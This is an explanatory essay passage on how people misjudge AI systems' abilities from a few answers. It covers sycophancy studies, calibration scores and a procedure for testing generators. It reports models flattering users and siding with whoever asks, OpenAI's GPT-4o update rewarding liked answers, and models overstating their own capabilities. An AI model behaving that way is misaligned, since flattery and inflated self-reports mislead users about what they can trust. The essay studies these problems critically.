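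These rates are imperfect evidence, because softened criticism may be ordinary tact and a Reddit forum is not a moral authority. The most convincing measure is how often a model clears both sides of a dispute, since the two verdicts conflict. But a model that cleared everyone regardless of what they wrote would score 100 per cent without estimating anything about the user.

It is also unclear whether better models are less sycophantic. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes early work in which larger models more often repeated the answer a user preferred. But *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) found that under pressure over several turns, larger models gave way up to 81.4 per cent less than smaller ones in the same family. Models built for reasoning gave way up to 21.6 per cent less.

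Users can't be relied on to object to sycophancy, either. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) reports studies with 877 participants that involved rating a chatbot's conversations. Participants disliked obsequiousness but tended to view a chatbot favourably when it showed excitement, which the scale also treats as part of sycophancy.

### What people conclude from one success

Users also have to judge what a system can do from the few answers they have seen. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied how people make this judgment. Participants first estimated how likely a language model was to answer a certain question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate.

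The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard tests, covering subjects from law to logic puzzles. Most random pairs of questions didn't change people's estimates, so the researchers trained a small language model, BERT, to find pairs that would. They collected 18,972 judgements in total. BERT could predict fairly well which answers would shift people's beliefs, and its predictions suggest that wrong answers do so more often than right ones.

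These inferences matter because people choose what to use a model for. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not basic calculus. The second is better, but a user who sees it solve an advanced problem may give it all three kinds of work in equal amounts, and a third of the results will be wrong. The user of the first model will soon learn to give it only arithmetic, and all the results will be right.

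Vafa and colleagues then measured how well people's expectations matched the performance of eight models. If $b$ is a person's belief that the model will get a question right, and $y$ is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, the score for that question is

$$\ell_\alpha = y\,b + \alpha\,(1-y)(1-b)$$

The first term rewards confidence in right answers, and the second rewards doubt about wrong ones. A larger $\alpha$ gives more weight to wrong answers, as a cautious user would. Each value of $\alpha$ corresponds to a person who uses the model only when their confidence is at least $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$. The results are rescaled so that a perfect score is 1.

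| Model | Uses it if 50% confident | If 90% confident | If 99% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, ranked first when mistakes carried a small penalty and last when they carried a large one. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can induce false confidence. That may be right, but the evidence in the last column is thin. At that setting nearly all the weight falls on wrong answers, so GPT-4's 0.379 means that people would have given its wrong answers roughly a 62 per cent chance of being right, compared with about 61 per cent for Alpaca's. The comparison used only 500 sampled pairs of questions for each model, and the beliefs are BERT's estimates of what people would think.

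The individual failures are more persuasive. Llama-2 correctly worked out where a footballer called Claire was playing after several players had swapped positions. People who saw this became more confident that it could solve a very similar problem about her teammate Alice, but it got that one wrong.

Nobody appears to have repeated this survey with current models, but related experiments have had broadly similar results. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) used school maths problems for which ChatGPT's success was unrelated to how hard people found them. Participants still expected it to do worse on problems that people find hard. They also became more optimistic after it solved a hard problem than after an easy one.

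In a second experiment, participants had to choose between a person and an AI for two types of problem. The AI succeeded 66 per cent of the time on both types, while people succeeded 78 per cent of the time on the easy type and 23 per cent on the hard type, so the best policy was to use the AI only for the hard type. Even after making 60 practice choices and seeing the result of each, 34 per cent of participants chose the AI for everything when it had a name and a human manner, compared with 15 per cent when the researchers presented it as a "black box".

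Expectations also carry over between unrelated tasks. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people worked with a simulated AI that was right 30 per cent of the time on grammar, 60 per cent on travel plans and 90 per cent on questions about pictures. When somebody's confidence in the AI was 10 points higher at the end of one task, it started 3 to 4 points higher in the next. Some carry-over is reasonable, since a system good at one thing is often good at others. But participants were slow to learn from results. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), a reanalysis of the same data, found that 67.3 per cent of reported beliefs did not change after feedback, though some people may have changed their minds by too little to report.

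### From the Mona Lisa to an unfamiliar painting

A person who could paint a perfect Mona Lisa could surely copy a minor portrait from the same period. If people judge AI the way Dreyfuss and Raux found, they will take a perfect Mona Lisa as strong evidence of the same general skill. But the Mona Lisa may be one of the easiest paintings for an image generator to reproduce, because the training data contain so many copies.

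Suppose a user thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a generator can reproduce little-known paintings accurately. Suppose also that a generator with this ability gets the Mona Lisa right 99 per cent of the time, and one without it 95 per cent of the time. A perfect Mona Lisa should then raise the user's estimate only to about 31 per cent, while a botched one should lower it to about 8. These figures are invented, but with any realistic ones, a failure would still change the estimate much more than a success.

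Users are also less able to spot errors in the unfamiliar painting, where errors are more likely. Few people would notice the wrong hands in a portrait they had never seen, though almost anybody would notice them in the Mona Lisa.

### A way to check

A user who plans to rely on a system for some kind of work can test it first:

1. Ask for the usual version, such as a famous painting or a standard problem.
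2. Change one detail so that the familiar answer becomes wrong.
3. Rename the subject. Describe the painting without its title, or give the people in the problem new names.
4. Repeat each version several times, in a new conversation each time.
5. Compare the results with a source, such as a museum's photograph or the original document.

A user who wants advice or an opinion can ask again from the other side of the dispute. The model should not side with the mother when she asks and with the teenager when the teenager asks. The user can also ask about something that doesn't exist, such as an invented painter. This test is useful because any biography the model gives must be false, and *PhantomBench* reports that models behave much the same way with invented concepts as with rare ones.

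Repeating a request matters because the answers can differ. When Klem and Peters sent each prompt to the apps three times, all three replies received the same rating only 75.8 per cent of the time, excluding the one-word verdicts, which were more consistent. Their results are also a reason to test the product one will use rather than rely on someone else's tests of the same model accessed another way.

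Comparing an output with a source is the step people are most likely to skip, and neither their own judgement nor the model's can replace it. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered law school admission test questions with an AI's help. Even with the most effective kind of support, they corrected only 47.5 per cent of the AI's wrong answers. Asking the model whether it can do the task is no substitute, since *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that models were overconfident about what they could do.

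Suppose a user requests ten famous paintings, then the same ten with one detail changed in each. The system gets all ten originals right and three of the altered versions. The user wants to know how often it would succeed in the long run, but ten attempts of each kind leave a lot of uncertainty.

| Requests | Correct | 95% interval for the long-run success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 10 of 10 | 69% to 100% |
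| Altered | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |

The 69 per cent is the success rate at which ten successes in a row would happen only 2.5 per cent of the time, since $0.69^{10}$ is about 0.025. A perfect score on ten requests is therefore compatible with a system that fails more than a quarter of the time. The altered score is even less precise, since the system's true success rate could be anywhere from close to zero to nearly two in three. With 30 successes in 100, the interval would narrow to between 21 and 40 per cent.

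The gap between the two scores is clearer than either score alone. For seven of the paintings, the system got only one version right, and each time it was the usual one. If the changes had made no difference, the probability of this would be 1 in 128, the same as tossing seven heads in a row. So the user has good reason to think the system does worse when requests like these depart from the familiar picture.

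The user still doesn't know why the system failed to make the changes. It may have been reproducing the familiar picture, or the changes may have involved things it draws badly in any picture. Describing the woman without naming the painting helps to separate these possibilities. If the system then succeeds, the title was probably bringing back the usual picture. If it still fails, the change itself may be too difficult for it.

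A gap also doesn't show that the system lacks some understanding that people have. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) gave people and 46 open models pairs of everyday problems that differed by a single word. Both people and models could say that soup gets warmer in one situation, but they had trouble when the soup was on the table and the answer was "colder". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a model may fail a single test because of the prompt's format, just as a child may fail a test of whether she understands false beliefs because the wording confused her.

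Ten altered paintings are also a small and rather special sample of what someone might request. If 80 per cent of a user's requests are for usual versions of paintings and the rest are for altered ones, these scores suggest a success rate of about 86 per cent. If half are for altered ones, the rate drops to 65 per cent. So the system could be good enough for someone making a slideshow of famous paintings but useless for a cartoonist who parodies them.

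### Whether the mechanism matters

None of these tests requires the user to know how the system works, so somebody might object that the mechanism is irrelevant to trust. People rely on medicines whose action nobody fully understands, because trials have shown how often they work. A large enough set of tests could show how often an AI system works.

Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) strengthens the objection. It describes ADeLe, a method that scores each task on 18 dimensions, such as how much attention and reasoning it demands. Researchers run a model on many scored tasks to build a profile of its abilities, then use the profile to predict whether it will succeed on a new task. One dimension is how unusual the task is, so a profile could predict that a model will do poorly on rare requests even if nobody knows whether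 learned associations are the cause.

This method improves on average scores. According to *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), the paper behind ADeLe, a score such as 79.8 per cent on a maths test is little help in predicting whether a model will get a particular question right, or even how it will do on other maths tests. But the method still assumes that success on new tasks depends on the same abilities, in the same way, as success on the tasks already tested. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) argues that theory gives no reason to expect a model's performance on one set of inputs to carry over to different ones. That seems too strong if ADeLe's predictions hold up, but it is a fair warning about inputs unlike any that researchers have tried.

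For example, the taxi model trained on shortest routes had an excellent score on ordinary trips, and more tests on such trips would only have confirmed it. Someone who suspected that the model had a patchy map would have thought to test detours, where it did far worse.

OpenAI had the same difficulty with GPT-4o. According to its account of the update, the standard evaluations generally looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was "slightly off", but OpenAI ran no test for sycophancy before release and went ahead. The update added a reward signal for answers that people liked, which was a reason to look for flattery before anyone had measured it. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time.

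A user can seldom infer a model's success rate from its mechanism, though. Seedream 5 Pro tends to draw clocks at ten past ten, which might have led a user to expect failure on any other time, yet it drew the requested times correctly. The tendency was a good reason to test other times, but testing was needed to show that it didn't cause errors.

Sometimes no test is possible. Suppose a user asks for a painting that burned two centuries ago and survives only as a line in an inventory, "a lady in green with a small dog". Nobody can compare the result with the original, and good scores on surviving paintings don't help, because the generator could have learned those from photographs. The user has to rely on what is known about how generators fill gaps. They tend to add whatever usually accompanies the words in the request, so the lady's face, the room and the breed of the dog will come from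 other paintings, however convincing they look.
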